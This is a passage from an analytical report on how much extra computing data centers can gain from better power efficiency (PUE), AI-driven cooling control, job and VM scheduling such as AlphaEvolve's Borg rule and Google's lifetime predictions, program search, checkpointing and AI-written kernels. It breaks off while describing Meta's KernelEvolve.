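Servers receive the site's power divided by its PUE, so lowering PUE from a to b on a fixed supply raises IT power by a ÷ b − 1. The gain is largest at the ideal PUE of 1.0, where it equals the old overhead. At Google's PUE of 1.09, that limit is 9%.

| Starting PUE | Site energy saved if overhead falls 15% | Extra IT power from that cut | Extra IT power with no overhead at all |
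|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (Google's fleet) | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9% |
| 1.12 (Google's fleet in 2016) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 1.36 (industry, weighted by size) | 4.0% | 4.1% | 36% |
| 1.52 (industry, per facility) | 5.1% | 5.4% | 52% |

No data center can achieve the figures in the last column, because every power conversion loses some electricity. Even lowering the PUE of Google's whole fleet to the 1.04 achieved at its campus in Lancaster, Ohio, would free only enough electricity to increase the fleet's IT power by just under 5%.

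A 15% cut in overhead is also optimistic for most sites. Suppose a controller saves 10% of the cooling energy, roughly as in the Trane trial. At a PUE of 1.52, if cooling makes up three-quarters of the overhead, PUE falls to 1.48 and the servers get 2.6% more power. At a PUE of 1.09, if cooling makes up 37.5% of the overhead, as Evans and Gao's figures imply, the servers get 0.3% more.

Old estimates of cooling's share of electricity use can inflate these results. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) repeats a common figure from earlier research that cooling takes 30 to 40% of a data center's electricity. But the entire overhead, including cooling, is 34% of the total at a PUE of 1.52 and 8% at 1.09.

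Small percentage savings can still be worthwhile. Google's data centers used 42 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). At a PUE of 1.09, about 3.5 terawatt-hours of that was overhead. Cutting the overhead by 15% would save about half a terawatt-hour a year, or an average of about 60 MW.

### What separates 1.52 from 1.09

A site that went from the industry's average PUE of 1.52 to Google's 1.09 could give its servers 39% more power from the same total supply. Software can achieve only a small part of that gain, because most of the difference comes from the building, the climate and the age of the equipment.

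Google's campuses show the effect of location, since one company designs and runs them all. Their yearly PUEs for 2026 range from 1.04 in Lancaster to 1.15 in Storey County, Nevada. Storey County's quarterly PUE rose from 1.09 in early 2025 to 1.22 that summer, which more than doubled the overhead. Equipment also matters. In 2012 Google reported that new cooling hardware had lowered the PUEs of two older data centers from 1.22 and 1.19 to 1.14, cutting overhead by about a third at the first and a quarter at the second. The 1.14 figure came from a winter quarter, so the weather probably helped.

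Google's fleet average PUE has fallen from 1.12 to 1.09 in the ten years since the DeepMind trial. The same supply can now deliver 2.8% more IT power, but that gain comes from new buildings and retrofits as well as learned controllers. Expansion into hot places like Nevada raised the average, so the controllers may have helped a little more than it suggests. Some older campuses improved a lot, with Singapore going from 1.20 to 1.12 and Dublin from 1.15 to 1.08. The first campus at Council Bluffs, Iowa, is still at 1.11. Google doesn't publish a breakdown of the causes.

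The industry's average PUE fell quickly at first, then almost stopped falling. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 2.50 in 2007, 1.65 in 2014 and 1.52 in 2026. In the early years, operators made cheap fixes, such as letting the supply air run warmer, separating hot aisles from cold ones, covering gaps in the racks and installing better motors. They also improved their cooling controls, so at many sites a learned controller would have to improve on controls that engineers already upgraded a decade ago.

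Since then the average has fallen mainly because operators build better new sites. They rarely close the old ones, and more than a quarter of the survey's respondents work in data centers over 15 years old. High equipment prices and long delivery times give operators a reason to keep those sites open. Further upgrades to an old building tend to be expensive, and some would mean taking customers' applications offline. Much new construction is in deserts and the subtropics, where it's harder to cool with outside air.

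The slowly improving average PUE also understates the industry's efficiency gains because it counts a small server room and a giant campus equally. Uptime Institute, which runs the survey, found that the average weighted by capacity, now 1.36, has been improving faster since at least 2024. The share of surveyed sites with at least 30 MW of IT capacity doubled from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2026 (Uptime Institute, 2026). Starting from the weighted average, matching Google would add about 25% to computing, compared with 39% from the unweighted average.

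*Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) found that 37% of sites drawing under 1 MW had a PUE below 1.5, compared with 67% of those above 20 MW. Only a third of sites more than 20 years old were below 1.5. Some data centers in the Middle East, Africa and the hotter parts of Asia run below 1.3, so a hot climate doesn't rule out a low PUE. Dietrich and Donnellan think many facilities could improve with better procedures and staff training, which suggests that software could also save some electricity at badly run sites.

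The sites that waste the most electricity per server are often too small to justify the work of improving their cooling control. A 15% cut in overhead saves 78 kW at a site with 1 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.52, but 1,350 kW at a site with 100 MW and a PUE of 1.09. A vendor who must survey each plant, add sensors and agree on safety limits will earn far more at the larger site, although the percentage saving there is about a quarter as large.

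Many operators are also reluctant to let AI choose settings. In the 2026 survey, 31% of respondents would let a trained AI system choose settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. 71% would let one analyze sensor data and alarms.

### Liquid cooling leaves less to save and more to adjust

The newest AI chips give off too much heat for air cooling to handle economically, so operators pipe liquid through the server cabinets. Liquid carries heat better than air and can cool the chips even when it is fairly warm, which reduces the need for chillers. Donnellan and colleagues expect this to lower average PUE over the longer term. Liquid cooling also leaves less overhead for a controller to reduce.

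Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, uses only liquid cooling. Jadhav and Liu built a physics-based model of the cooling system and tested it against operating records from 2023. The plant ran its pumps at nearly fixed speeds regardless of the computers' workload, moving about 200 kg of water per second in winter and 350 to 400 kg in summer. Half the time, the flow was at least 1.5 times what the equipment needed. Pump power rises with roughly the cube of the flow, so at 1.5 times the needed flow, the pumps use about 3.4 times the needed power.

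The researchers then calculated that changing only the flow would have cut cooling energy by 20.4%. Also letting the water run about 2.7°C warmer would have raised the saving to 30.1%, because the tower fans, which used 73% of the cooling energy, would have had less work to do. With limits on how fast pumps and temperatures may change, the saving would have been 27.8%.

The pumps and fans in the model used only 1,814 megawatt-hours in the year, so the 27.8% saving comes to about 505 megawatt-hours. This is under 1% of the energy used by the computers, which gave off 7 to 12 MW of heat almost constantly. The saving was calculated rather than measured in a trial, and it falls to about 21% if pump power rises with the square of the flow.

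None of it required learning from data. The best flow for the first strategy follows from one equation:

minimum flow = heat ÷ (branch's share of the flow × heat capacity of the coolant × (42°C − supply temperature))

The plant calculates this for each of three branches of pipe and uses the highest result. An engineer could program this rule in an afternoon, although fitting variable-speed control and convincing the operators would take longer. The rule would achieve nearly three-quarters of the practical saving.

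Learned control is more promising inside the cabinets, where there are many more settings. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) provides a simulated liquid-cooling system for comparing controllers. It extends a model of Frontier that Brewer, Wojda and Shin (2024), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale*, checked against six months of the machine's sensor records. A controller chooses the coolant temperature and pump flow for each cabinet, the water temperature at each cooling tower, and the valve openings that divide a cabinet's coolant among groups of servers. It can therefore send more coolant to a busy group than to an idle one.

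Naug and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rules based on an industry guideline in a simulation with five cabinets. Their best learned controller used 13% less cooling-tower power than the rules and kept the servers between 20 and 40°C for 96% of the time, compared with 77% under the rules. A learned controller without valve control kept the servers in that range only 65% of the time. Applying learned control to the towers alone increased tower power use by 4%.

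The savings were less consistent when the researchers moved the five-cabinet controller to larger systems without retraining it. It used almost the same tower power as the rules with 10 cabinets, 2% more with 15, and 20% less with 25. It held temperatures better than the rules at all three sizes. In the original system, a different learning algorithm saved 5%, compared with 13% for the first. The rules may also be a weak baseline, since they left servers outside their intended temperature range nearly a quarter of the time, which few operators would accept.

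For liquid-cooled machines, keeping temperatures even may be more valuable than saving electricity, because chips slow down when they get hot. LC-Opt doesn't measure computing speed, so it doesn't show how large that benefit is.

### What PUE leaves out

A controller can improve PUE while increasing total electricity use. The fans inside a server run on IT power, so their energy is counted as computing in PUE. For example, if a site's servers use 100 units of energy and its overhead is 20, its PUE is 1.20. Letting the room get warmer might save 3 units of cooling but make the server fans speed up and use 4 more. PUE would improve to 1.16, while total energy would rise from 120 to 121.

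PUE can also get worse when total energy use falls. If liquid cooling removes fans that used 5 of a site's 100 units of server energy and the overhead stays at 10, the total falls from 110 to 105, but PUE rises from 1.10 to about 1.105. This mismatch is a particular risk for software that learns to minimize PUE, as DeepMind's first system did. Total site power for the same computing work is a safer target.

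PUE also leaves out water use. Evaporating water removes heat with little electricity, so a site can often lower its PUE by using more water. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 summary on energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, compared the 20 largest data center operators. Seven didn't publish their water use per unit of computing energy. Among the 13 that reported both measures, Meta had the lowest combination of PUE and water use, followed by Amazon Web Services, which paid for the research. The figures are hard to compare because some companies count all the water they take in, while others count only what they don't return.

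PUE's biggest omission is still that it doesn't measure whether servers do anything useful with their electricity. Donnellan and colleagues found that 79% of operators track PUE, but only about 42% track how busy their servers are, even after excluding companies that rent space to other firms' machines. PUE can even discourage operators from switching off idle servers, because some overhead stays the same however few servers are running. An operator that switches off an idle tenth of its servers will use less electricity but may well report a higher PUE. Google blamed light loads for several of its worst PUE readings, including an annual 1.31 at one building in 2015.

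## How can AI keep more of the installed machines busy?

As a graduate student at Stanford, Christina Delimitrou worked on large computer systems with Christos Kozyrakis and found that many ran at only 15% of their capacity, according to Newsbeast's *Ελληνίδα καθηγήτρια του MIT παλεύει να τιθασεύσει την τεράστια κατανάλωση ενέργειας*. Now an associate professor at MIT, she has a group that uses machine learning to manage shared hardware in cloud systems and also redesigns the servers. Environmental News Network's *Using AI to Mitigate the Growing Environmental Threat of Data Centers* summarizes MIT's October 2026 profile of this work.

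The 15% figure is too old to describe today's AI clusters. It also isn't comparable with the 95% Google reports for its TPUs, because that figure reflects how often jobs have all their chips, not how heavily they use them.

AI can help keep more machines busy by placing jobs better, by adjusting how a group of machines shares its work, and possibly by getting crashed jobs running again sooner. The best measurements so far are for placement.

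### Packing jobs by processor and memory

Every job needs some processor cores and some memory, and the scheduler has to find a machine with enough of both. Computer scientists treat this as a packing problem in which the machines are bins with two capacities and the jobs are items with two sizes. No known method finds the best packing quickly in every case. Jobs also arrive one at a time, so the scheduler must place each one without knowing what comes next.

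Suppose a machine has 16 cores and 64 GB of memory, and the scheduler gives it three jobs that each need 5 cores and 6 GB. One core and 46 GB are left over. Almost no job can use that combination, so the memory is stranded, meaning it is free but the machine has too few cores left to use it. If the scheduler had instead placed two of those jobs with one that needed 6 cores and 50 GB, it would have filled all the cores and left only 2 GB unused.

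Google's scheduler, Borg, chooses a machine for each job using a heuristic, a short rule that scores the suitable machines. Engineers normally write such rules by hand, but Google found a better one using AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's program-search system.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

An engineer using AlphaEvolve must supply a complete program and a scoring function (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The initial program can be crude, and it has markers around the code that AlphaEvolve may change. The scoring function runs any version of the program and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers better.

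AlphaEvolve then takes a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with earlier programs and their scores. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. The system applies the edits and runs the new program, usually on easy tests first to avoid wasting much time on broken code. It stores the program with its score and starts again.

Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer but better ones.

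The database maintains several separate populations and keeps good programs of different kinds, not just the highest scorers, because a program with a middling score may contain an idea that becomes useful later. When the researchers gave the models the same starting program every time, instead of one from the database, results were worse on both of the mathematical problems used for the comparison.

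The method works only where a computer can score the candidates. A search may need thousands of them, and nobody could try thousands of scheduling rules on a working data center, so a good simulator is essential. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to outside companies, which must also start by writing a scoring function. Google has also used AlphaEvolve on chip programs and, according to Google DeepMind (2026), on storage and compilers.

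### The rule it found for Borg

Borg first rules out the machines that can't run a job, then ranks the rest. AlphaEvolve started from the ranking rule already in use and arrived at this one:

c = cores the job needs ÷ cores free on the machine

m = memory the job needs ÷ memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Other objectives aside, the machine with the highest score gets the job. For a job that needs 2 cores and 8 GB:

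| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 2 cores, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 4 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |

The last two terms of the formula penalize imbalance. Together they equal 2 when the job would take the same share of the free cores as of the free memory, and they grow as the two shares differ more. The machine with 8 cores could hold four copies of this job with nothing left over, while the one with 4 cores could hold only two and would leave 48 GB of memory unused.

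The first two terms lower the score of a machine that the job would nearly fill, so the 2-core machine, which the job fits exactly, ranks below the 8-core one. A traditional "best fit" rule would choose the 2-core machine because it would have the least unused capacity. Novikov and colleagues describe the new rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so it may not work as well for other operators.

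During the search, a simulator scored each candidate on historical snapshots of jobs and machines from across Google's fleet. The team then tested the winner on recent data that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, and Google rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded, or about one machine in 140. The rule had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported the result.

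The comparison is fairer than those in most of the cooling trials, because the old rule was the one Google used in production. But Novikov and colleagues give no error range for the 0.7% and don't explain how they separated the new rule's effect from other changes in the fleet.

Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have used a neural network to do the ranking. The team chose the code because it performed better and because engineers could read it, debug it, predict its behavior and deploy it easily. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) adds that neural policies need complicated training and deployment systems and take time to run. A bad rule in Borg would also do limited damage, because it could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that Borg had already ruled out.

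Google DeepMind describes the gain as 0.7% of the company's "worldwide compute resources", but the formula contains only processor cores and memory. Placing a training job on thousands of TPUs that must sit close together is a different problem. The 0.7% therefore doesn't measure any increase in the use of AI chips, and multiplying a site's FLOP/s by 1.007 would be a mistake.

### Predicting how long a job will last

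The packing rule ignores how long each virtual machine (VM) will run. Cloud customers rent VMs, which behave like separate computers but share a physical host. If one small VM stays on a host after the others have gone, Google can't rent the whole host to a customer who needs it or put it into low-power mode. Security updates are also faster on empty hosts. So it would help to know when each VM will end.

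*LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) found that 88% of Google's VMs last less than an hour, but the remaining 12% use 98% of the processor time. Mistaking a long-lived VM for a short-lived one could leave a host occupied for months. If 1% of the VMs a model labels short-lived are really long-lived, a host that receives 70 VMs with that label has a 51% chance of getting at least one long-lived VM (1 − 0.99⁷⁰).

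Google's model keeps updating its estimate of a VM's expected remaining life, based on how long the VM has already run. For one group of VMs, the estimate was 0.2 days at the start, 4 days after the first day and 10 days after a week. The estimate rose because the short-lived VMs had ended by then, leaving mostly long-lived ones.

The model is a set of decision trees, much smaller than a language model, and it makes a typical prediction in 9 microseconds. Google built it into Borg instead of running it on separate servers. Borg would have scheduled those servers while depending on their predictions, so a failure in either could have spread to the other, according to *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025).

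Ling and colleagues designed three algorithms around these predictions.

**NILAS** looks for a host that the new VM won't keep occupied much longer. It calculates

delay = max(VM's predicted end − host's predicted end, 0)

where the host's end is the time when its last current VM should finish. NILAS sorts the delays into bands, such as 60 to 90 minutes, and favors hosts in the lower bands. It acts only as a tie-breaker between hosts that Borg's more important criteria rank equally, which made it easier to add to a working system.

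**LAVA** deliberately puts VMs with different lifetimes on the same host. If a host has a long-lived VM, LAVA fills the spare capacity, where possible, with VMs expected to last no more than about a tenth as long. Even if one of them runs several times longer than predicted, it will probably finish before the long-lived VM does.

When engineers need to clear a host, **LARS** first moves the VMs that have the longest left to run, so that some of the others end before they need to be moved.

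Only NILAS has live results. In three trials, Google split a pool of hosts in half and used NILAS on one half. The share of empty hosts rose by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points. Two trials on whole pools showed increases of 4.9 and 6.1 points, but with wide uncertainty. The 95% interval for the 4.9-point increase is 0.5 to 9.2 points. Across the fleet, the increase was 4 points for the one VM family that used NILAS.

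In simulations, LAVA produced 0.4 points more empty hosts than NILAS. LARS reduced VM moves by about 4.5%, but that simulation gave it perfect knowledge of every VM's lifetime, which no real scheduler would have.

The amount of computing NILAS adds is harder to estimate. Ling and colleagues note that raising the share of empty hosts by one percentage point can be worth 1% of a cluster's capacity. This holds only if the operator does something with those hosts, such as switching them off, renting them out or holding fewer machines in reserve.

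In one whole-pool trial, stranded processors also fell by 3% and stranded memory by 2%. It is unclear from the paper whether these are percentage points of total capacity or percentages of what was stranded before. If a tenth of the processors had been stranded, the reduction would free 3% of all processors in the first case but only 0.3% in the second.

The split-pool trials are the best evidence because both halves ran under the same changing workloads. The gain from NILAS can't simply be added to the 0.7% from AlphaEvolve's rule, since both change how Borg ranks machines and neither paper reports their combined effect. The reported VM trials covered two families of ordinary cloud machines, so they provide little evidence about AI chips.

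### Cheap searches, mostly in simulators

Program search costs very little once a simulator exists. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to 11 problems in computer systems. Each search took at most 12 hours and cost at most about $20, though researchers first spent between a few hours and a few days setting up each problem.

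One of the problems was how to use spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60 to 90% less than normal ones but that the provider can reclaim at any moment. A job with a deadline should run on spot instances when possible and switch to full-price machines only when it would otherwise finish late. The best published rule keeps the job moving at a steady pace. If the job falls behind, the rule is to use any available spot instance, even one that is likely to be reclaimed soon. Each switch takes set-up time, so the job can change machines repeatedly while making little progress.

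OpenEvolve's best rule tracks how stable the spot instances have been lately. When they look unreliable and the deadline is far enough away, it has the job wait. In simulation, the rule met every deadline and increased cost savings by an average of 7% over the published rule. The search used 30% of the test records, and the final score came from the full set, which apparently included that 30%. Google's test was stricter because none of its data had been used in the search.

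Two months later, the Berkeley group's *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran three search systems three times each on ten problems, using two language models. On the spot-instance problem, OpenEvolve's average cost was now higher than the human rule's, at 112.7 with GPT-5 and 107.4 with Gemini 3, compared with 101.7. These searches stopped after 100 rounds, while the earlier one had run for 400. Another system, GEPA, beat the human rule, averaging 99.1 with GPT-5 and 95.7 with Gemini 3.

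An operator can run a $20 search many times and keep the best program, so a poor average is not a serious problem. But the more programs the operator tries, the more likely it is that the best one did well on the test data by luck, which makes the final check on new data more important. Repeated attempts also failed on some problems. For moving data between clouds, the average solutions found with GPT-5 cost 10 to 52% more than the human one.

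Two of the Berkeley problems directly concerned AI chips. In one, the program had to decide which models to load on which GPUs. With GPT-5, all three search systems beat the published method by about 20%, and the results hardly varied between runs. This is the more promising case, although it was also simulated.

The other involved mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Some experts are used more than others, which overloads the GPUs that hold them, so software spreads copies of these experts across more GPUs. An open-source program from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek took 540 milliseconds to work out a new arrangement, and an unnamed AI lab's private version took 19.6. *Barbarians at the Gate* reports in its text that OpenEvolve's program was five times faster than the private version, but its summary table lists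 it as only twice as fast.

Either way, it found arrangements that were no better balanced. The average GPU did about 66% as much work as the busiest one. If the others have to wait for the busiest GPU, they lose about a third of their time, and calculating the same arrangement faster doesn't recover it. Faster calculation would help mainly if demand changed so quickly that the system had to rebalance very often.

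A rule that suits one workload may not suit another. Dwivedula and colleagues used program search to find rules for what a cache, a small store of frequently used data, should delete when it fills up. Each rule matched or beat all 14 existing methods on the record of requests used to find it. But one of those rules beat all 14 on only 48% of the records in its collection, and on average across the collection it performed worse than an established human-designed method. The researchers intended the rules to be specialized, but this means an operator would need to repeat the search as its workload changed.

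Few of these programs are used in working data centers. The November 2026 survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* discusses several studies that used simulators or similar tests to score candidate programs for managing computing work. Some of the studies had checked their results on real clusters, but only AlphaEvolve's program had reached production.

### Rewriting the rules while the system runs

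Operators most need to repeat the search when serving models, which means running finished models for users. Demand can jump within minutes, and the number of GPUs in the cluster may change. The operator needs a plan for how to divide each model across GPUs, how many GPUs each model gets and where to send each request. When demand changes, a new plan may be better, but switching takes time.

Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOPOIESIS*, express the time needed to handle a given stream of requests as

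total time = first plan's set-up and serving time + Σ (stale + switching + serving)

where the sum covers every later plan. "Stale" is the time spent working under the old plan while the software calculates the new one. "Switching" is the slower period when GPUs move data and change roles. A more careful calculation produces a better plan but lengthens the stale period, and a bigger rearrangement speeds up serving later but lengthens the switch.

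No fixed policy handles this well in all conditions. In one of the team's experiments, a policy tuned for steady demand had 40% lower throughput during bursts than one that adapted. A policy tuned for bursts had 35% lower throughput when demand was steady.

AUTOPOIESIS uses program search to keep rewriting the policy while the cluster is working. The policy has one function that decides when to make a new plan and another that makes it. The serving system records recent requests and available GPUs, and a separate process replays that record in a simulator to test new versions of both functions. The language model receives the three kinds of time for each version as well as the total. In one example, a version that made smaller changes more often cut switching time from 12 seconds to 4 and total time from 44.8 seconds to 33.5.

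Jiang and colleagues report that their system outperformed leading serving systems by 34% on average and by up to 53%. Those systems also change their plans as demand shifts, but they follow fixed policies written by people. The test clusters had 32 to 64 GPUs, far fewer than a large AI company uses, and the workloads were sampled from real request records.

The percentages are much larger than Borg's 0.7% partly because the starting points differ. Google improved one rule in a scheduler it had refined for years and measured the effect over its whole fleet, including machines where placement was already good. Jiang and colleagues tested conditions that change often, where a fixed policy performs worst. An operator with steady demand should expect a smaller gain than they found.

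Continuous rewriting also gives up some of the benefit Google saw in using readable code. People can still read the functions, but a new version goes into service as soon as it scores higher in the simulator, which leaves little time to read it first. The system stops candidate programs that run too long. It is less clear what would happen if the simulator modeled an unusual burst of demand incorrectly, when a mistake would affect the most users.

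### Training time lost to failures

Even when a scheduler fills every machine, work can be lost when one breaks. Delimitrou's group built Seer, a tool that uses deep learning to predict and prevent faults in web applications before users notice, according to Newsbeast. Large training runs are more fragile than web applications.

Part of the loss depends on how often the software saves a checkpoint. If each save pauses training for s minutes, saves are T minutes apart and failures occur every M minutes on average, then

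share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, which on average happen halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when T = √(2sM). The 103 interruptions in Reflection AI's Beam run came about five hours apart on average. At that rate, with an assumed one-minute pause for each save, the best interval would be about 25 minutes and the loss about 8%. Saving every hour would raise the loss to nearly 12%. Cutting the pause to six seconds and saving every eight minutes would lower it to under 3%, so faster saves can reduce the loss more than better timing can.

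Program search looks well suited to scheduling checkpoints, because a simulator could replay a log of past failures against each proposed schedule. But the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* found that nobody had applied language-model agents to the timing and placement of checkpoints, or to stragglers, the slow machines that hold back the rest of a job. The survey also describes SchedMate, which adds language models to existing schedulers. The models read source code, logs and records of past jobs to estimate how long a job will take, cancel bad placements and diagnose failures. Diagnosing failures is useful, but it doesn't show how much training time is recovered.

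Beam's figures give a rough idea of how much time faster recovery could save. The median times for rescheduling the job and restarting the trainer add up to just under 10 minutes. At that rate, its 103 recoveries would take about 17 hours, or 3% of the run. A few very long outages could make the true figure higher. Training also returns to normal speed slowly after each restart, which leaves some more time to save.

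Preventing failures and fixing their causes helped more than faster restarts would have. The conventional engineering fixes near the end of Beam's run raised its goodput by 19 percentage points. If an AI system, or anyone else, had found the same fixes a week earlier, the run would have kept about 32 more hours of progress, nearly twice as much as instant restarts would have saved.

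## How do AI systems write faster programs for AI chips?

Once a job has all its chips and keeps running, its speed depends largely on its kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation. Engineers have traditionally tuned kernels by hand. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic now give some of this work to language models.

### Why the same multiplication can be fast or slow

To find one number in the product of two matrices, a chip multiplies each number in a row of the first matrix by the matching number in a column of the second, then adds up the results. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes about 137 billion operations. At its peak of 989 TFLOP/s, an H100 could finish in 0.14 milliseconds, but only if the numbers arrive fast enough.

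The H100's main memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Dividing the chip's peak speed by this rate shows that it must perform about 295 operations per byte to reach that peak. A simple program that fetches a new row and column for every number in the answer performs only half an operation per byte, because it does one multiplication and one addition for each pair of 16-bit numbers, which take up four bytes. This limits the chip to about 1.7 TFLOP/s, less than 0.2% of its peak.

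Kernels avoid this by working on tiles. The chip loads parts of several rows and columns into a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units and uses each number many times before discarding it. For a square tile of the answer with T rows and T columns,

operations per byte = 2T² ÷ 4T = T ÷ 2

A tile size of 128 gives 64 operations per byte, or about 214 TFLOP/s. A tile size of 256 doubles both. Real kernels can do better because neighboring tiles share data through the chip's cache.

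Bigger tiles aren't always faster, though. They have to fit in the fast memory, and there must be enough of them to occupy the chip's processing blocks. If the result matrix has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, 256-by-256 tiles divide it into only 64 pieces, leaving more than half of an H100's 132 processing blocks idle. Using 128-by-128 tiles makes 256 pieces, which keep nearly every block busy for two rounds. The best tile size therefore depends on the shape of the matrices. Novikov and colleagues point out that it also depends on the sizes that suit the chip's matrix unit, the memory needed by surrounding operations, and details of the compiler.

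Fusing operations also reduces memory traffic. A model usually applies a simple operation to a matrix product right away, such as replacing its negative numbers with zero. If a separate kernel does this, it must read the whole matrix from main memory and write it back. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that moves 67 million bytes and takes about 20 microseconds, a seventh of the ideal time for the multiplication. A fused kernel does the extra step while the numbers are still in fast memory. FlashAttention combines fusing and tiling for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to others in the text. It avoids writing a very large table of intermediate results to main memory.

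All of these choices depend on the chip. Meta uses Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own accelerator, MTIA, and its engineers describe the differences in *KernelEvolve* (2026). The three kinds of chip arrange their fast memory differently. One version of MTIA has a grid of 64 processors that can pass data to their neighbors instead of each reading it from memory. Nvidia's chips also change between generations. The H100's generation added a unit that copies blocks of data in the background, and engineers must restructure older kernels to use it.

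### Hand tuning, autotuning and language-model search

To tune a kernel by hand, an engineer measures what slows it down, rewrites that part and measures again. Meta's engineers estimate that each kernel takes an expert two to eight weeks per type of chip, and a new hardware generation arrives every 12 to 18 months. To cover many matrix shapes, engineers also write heuristics that choose a tile size based on the matrix's dimensions. A good heuristic works immediately on a new shape, but writing one requires detailed knowledge of the kernel and the chip.

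Autotuning replaces some of that knowledge with trial and error. A program times each setting on a list and keeps the fastest. One MTIA example has two block sizes and two buffer sizes, which makes four combinations to test. The program must repeat the tests whenever the shape of the data changes, which interrupts researchers' work. It also tries only the settings an engineer has listed, so it won't merge two kernels even if they would run faster as one.

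A language model can change the code itself. The search loop is the same one Google used to improve Borg's placement rule, with running time as the score. Unlike scheduling search, kernel search doesn't need a simulator because it can run each candidate on the real chip, although every test takes up an accelerator that could be doing other work.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Google trains its Gemini models using kernels written in Pallas, an extension of its JAX programming framework. One important kernel multiplies matrices. Google's experts had written a heuristic to choose that kernel's tile sizes, and Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a better one.

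The researchers collected realistic matrix shapes from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve used half of them in its search, timing each proposed heuristic on real TPUs. The researchers kept the other half to test whether the result also worked on other shapes. A bad heuristic could slow the kernel down but couldn't make its results wrong, because AlphaEvolve changed only how the kernel divided up the multiplication.

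The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' version and reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Finding it took days of automated experiments, while the usual approach takes several months of engineering. Google then put the heuristic into production.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, explains the gap between 23% and 1%. If a kernel takes up a share p of the total running time and becomes s times as fast, then

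share of total time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

For a 23% speedup, s is 1.23 and the part in brackets is 0.187. A total saving of 1% means that p was 0.01 ÷ 0.187, or about 5%. So even if this kernel had taken no time, Gemini's training would have been only about 5% shorter.

| Kernel's share of total time | Total time saved if the kernel is 1.23 times as fast | If it is twice as fast | If it takes no time |
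|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 30% | 5.6% | 15% | 30% |
| 70% | 13.1% | 35% | 70% |

A 1% saving is still useful at Google's scale. It adds nearly as much computing as a 15% cut in PUE overhead would across the company's fleet. The saving is also measured against a strong baseline, since specialists wrote the old heuristic. But Novikov and colleagues give no error range, and they don't say whether they timed whole training runs or calculated the 1% from the kernel's share of training time.

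In a harder test, AlphaEvolve directly edited the intermediate versions of a model's code that Google's XLA compiler produces. These versions exist mainly for debugging, and engineers don't normally edit them. The test used one configuration of FlashAttention from a model that Google serves on GPUs at large scale. The attention kernel ran 32% faster, and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs ran 15% faster.

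Unlike a change in tile size, these edits could have introduced errors, so the system compared each edited version with the original on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare cases, so human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues don't report what share of serving time this code used. If it was 20%, a 32% speedup would save just under 5% of total serving time.

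A year later, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure but gave no new figure for Gemini's kernels. They reported that Klarna, a payments company, had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving the model's quality. A faster kernel that performs the same calculation wouldn't make a model better, so at least part of that result probably came from changing the model or its training method.

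### How Meta's KernelEvolve works

Google's tiling search improved one heuristic, while Meta needs thousands of separate kernels. Meta has more than 1,500 models for ranking ads, which use over 200 operations just to prepare their data, and each combination of operation and chip may need its own kernel. A missing kernel can be worse than a slow one, because Meta may then have to prepare the data on separate servers. In one production system, this added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to a process that had to finish within 100 milliseconds.

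Meta built KernelEvolve to write these kernels automatically. An engineer specifies an operation, a chip and a performance goal. The system then writes, tests and revises kernels until it meets the goal, runs out of budget or stops making progress.

A language model generates the code. Meta has used its own models and outside ones, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5. These models write mostly in Triton, a language in which programmers describe operations on whole tiles of data and leave many details to a compiler. Many earlier systems had one fixed prompt for correcting errors and another for improving speed. KernelEvolve builds a new prompt for each attempt from the current code, its measurements, any error messages and the results of earlier attempts. This lets the model fix a wrong answer and a slow memory access at the same time.

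The system arranges the kernels in a tree, with each new version branching from an earlier one. It scores them as

score = running time of the compiled PyTorch version ÷ running time of the new kernel

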